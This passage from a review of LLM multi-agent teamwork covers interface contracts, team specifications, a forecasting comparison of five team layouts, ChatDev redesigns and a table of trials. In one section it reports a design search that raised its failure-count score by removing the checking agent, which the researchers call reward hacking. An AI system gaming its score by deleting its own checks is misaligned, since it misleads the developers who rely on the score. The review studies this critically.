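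Sharing full traces requires much more reading as a team grows. If each of *n* agents produces *t* tokens and reads everything the others produce, the team reads *n*(*n* − 1)*t* tokens in total. Five agents that produce 20,000 tokens each would read 400,000 in total. If each agent instead shared a 500-token summary, the total would fall to 10,000, but the summaries might leave out an important decision.

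A written interface contract is an option that takes fewer resources. Before any agent starts coding, the coordinator writes down what each piece of code must accept and return. For the web shop's refund function, the contract might give the function's name and state that it takes an order number and an amount in cents and returns a dictionary with two named fields. Each agent then works from the contract, and software checks the finished code against it.

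If the shared mental model account is right, a contract should prevent failures where two pieces of code meet but have little effect on bugs inside either piece. Such mismatches caused about half of the failures on ParallACT's complementary tasks, so even a perfect contract could prevent at most about half of those failures. The automatic check is important because agents don't always act on what they read, as the Jinja task showed, and a failed check is harder to ignore than a message or a contract. But the check would also catch errors that have nothing to do with a teammate, so a trial would need a group with the contract but not the check.

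### Writing down how the team works

Besides specifying the product in a contract, developers can specify the team, which corresponds to the team interaction model in the 1993 chapter. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes keeping this specification separate from the agents' own instructions. The specification covers which agents exist, who can write to whom, who decides what, when agents act, how the software combines their answers, when work ends and what happens if an agent fails to reply.

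Ao and colleagues had pointed out a problem in earlier comparisons of team layouts. If one layout also gives its agents more information, a better result may come from the information and not the layout. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore used the same model, tools and basic prompt in five layouts. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The error for each question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% for something that happens has an error of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

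| Layout | How it works | Average error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents | Three agents forecast separately and the software averages the results | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | A planner divides the question and combines the answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Agents read each other's forecasts and revise their own | 0.170 | $0.23 |
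| Consensus | Agents revise until their forecasts nearly match | 0.181 | $0.10 |

No layout beat the market price, which had an average error of 0.152, and no difference between layouts was statistically significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The layouts differed more clearly in cost, with three independent agents costing less than a debate or a planner with specialists and doing at least as well.

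Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted how each layout would affect two parts of the error, calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). They count three of their five predictions as correct, which is somewhat generous. For example, they expected the consensus layout to discriminate poorly and to have very little calibration error relative to the point the agents converged on. It did discriminate poorly, but it also had the worst calibration of the five layouts.

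The consensus result fits the distinction between similarity and accuracy, because this layout forces agents to agree without giving them any new evidence. But the experiment can't show whether an explicit specification prevents misunderstandings, because all five teams had one and all the agents had access to the same information.

### Changing who checks the work

Cemri and colleagues used their failure taxonomy to redesign ChatDev, which imitates a software company. Changes to the agents' roles or workflow raised its success rate by 9.4 points, and adding a check of the finished program against the user's high-level goal raised it by 15.6. The model stayed the same, so better design can remove some failures without a better model. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the study concluded that clearer roles and better orchestration are not enough on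 their own.

The two gains match three and five extra successes out of 32 tasks. If the test was that small, the changes differ by only two successes, too few to conclude that checking matters more than roles.

A check against the goal is a natural remedy for superficial reviews, though it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that another agent has already tested the program. It may reduce diffusion of responsibility if it makes the final test one agent's job, as appointing a safety lead did for the sepsis program. But most engineers would add such a check without knowing about the bystander effect, and it would probably help a single agent too. Giving a single agent the same check would show how much of the gain depends on having a team. The same question applies to the instructions that Hernandez and Wilson added to PARLEY.

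Another attempt to improve this kind of system shows how a fix can reduce recorded failures without improving the work. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program repeatedly rewrote an agent team's design and kept the versions with the best scores. A language model counted each version's failures using Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, and the score was

- score = 1 ÷ (1 + number of failures)

Early versions improved how the team managed context and added better steps for checking and communicating. A later version removed the checking agent. Suppose a team has three failures, two of which are faulty checks, and so scores 0.25. Removing the checker leaves one failure and doubles the score to 0.5, even though the program is no better. In the actual experiment, performance got worse. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Developers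 who use failure labels to judge a redesign therefore also need to measure whether the team completes its tasks.

### What each trial supports

The table lists where the idea for each change came from and whether the trial shows that the change worked for the predicted reason. "Concept" means the change follows from the research on human teams, and "engineering" means a developer would probably try it even without that research.

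| Change | Related concept | Result | Cost | Source of the idea | Worked for the predicted reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent profiles and team records (LLMA-Mem) | Transactive memory | About 1.5 points better than no memory, for the whole system | Fewer tokens than two other memory systems | Concept | Unknown, because no trial isolates the profiles |
| Searchable store of past runs | Transactive memory, mainly in name | 47% to 55% in ALFWorld, or 64% with better ranking; 18% to 20% in WebArena | 11–34% fewer tokens per success, once the store exists | Engineering | No test of the concept, because the agents work alone |
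| Running group summary (CoThinker) | Transactive memory, mainly in name | +5.5, −1.2 and −6.4 points for three models | About 20 times a single agent's output tokens, for the whole system | Engineering | No test of the concept, because all agents see the same problem |
| Directed discussion (Consilience) | Hidden profiles | 83%, compared with 26% for a fixed speaking order | At least 20 model calls per round with four agents and the safeguard | Concept | Partly, because requests for unshared facts mattered most, but the instructions may also have differed |
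| Fuller assignments (Anthropic) | Shared mental models | No separate result | About 15 times the tokens of a chat, for the whole system | Engineering | Unknown |
| Both requests in each agent's context (ParallACT) | Shared mental models | 56%, compared with 20% | More text for each agent to read | Both | Partly, because the instructions also changed |
| Explicit specification of the team | Shared mental models (who does what) | No significant difference between five layouts | $0.10 to $0.36 per question | Engineering | No test of the concept, because every team had a specification |
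| Changed roles or workflow (ChatDev) | Shared mental models (who does what) | +9.4 points | Little, if only the instructions change | Engineering | Unknown, because success rates don't show what the agents understood |
| Check against the high-level goal (ChatDev) | Diffusion of responsibility | +15.6 points | An extra check of each program | Engineering | Unknown, because the check might help a single agent as much |
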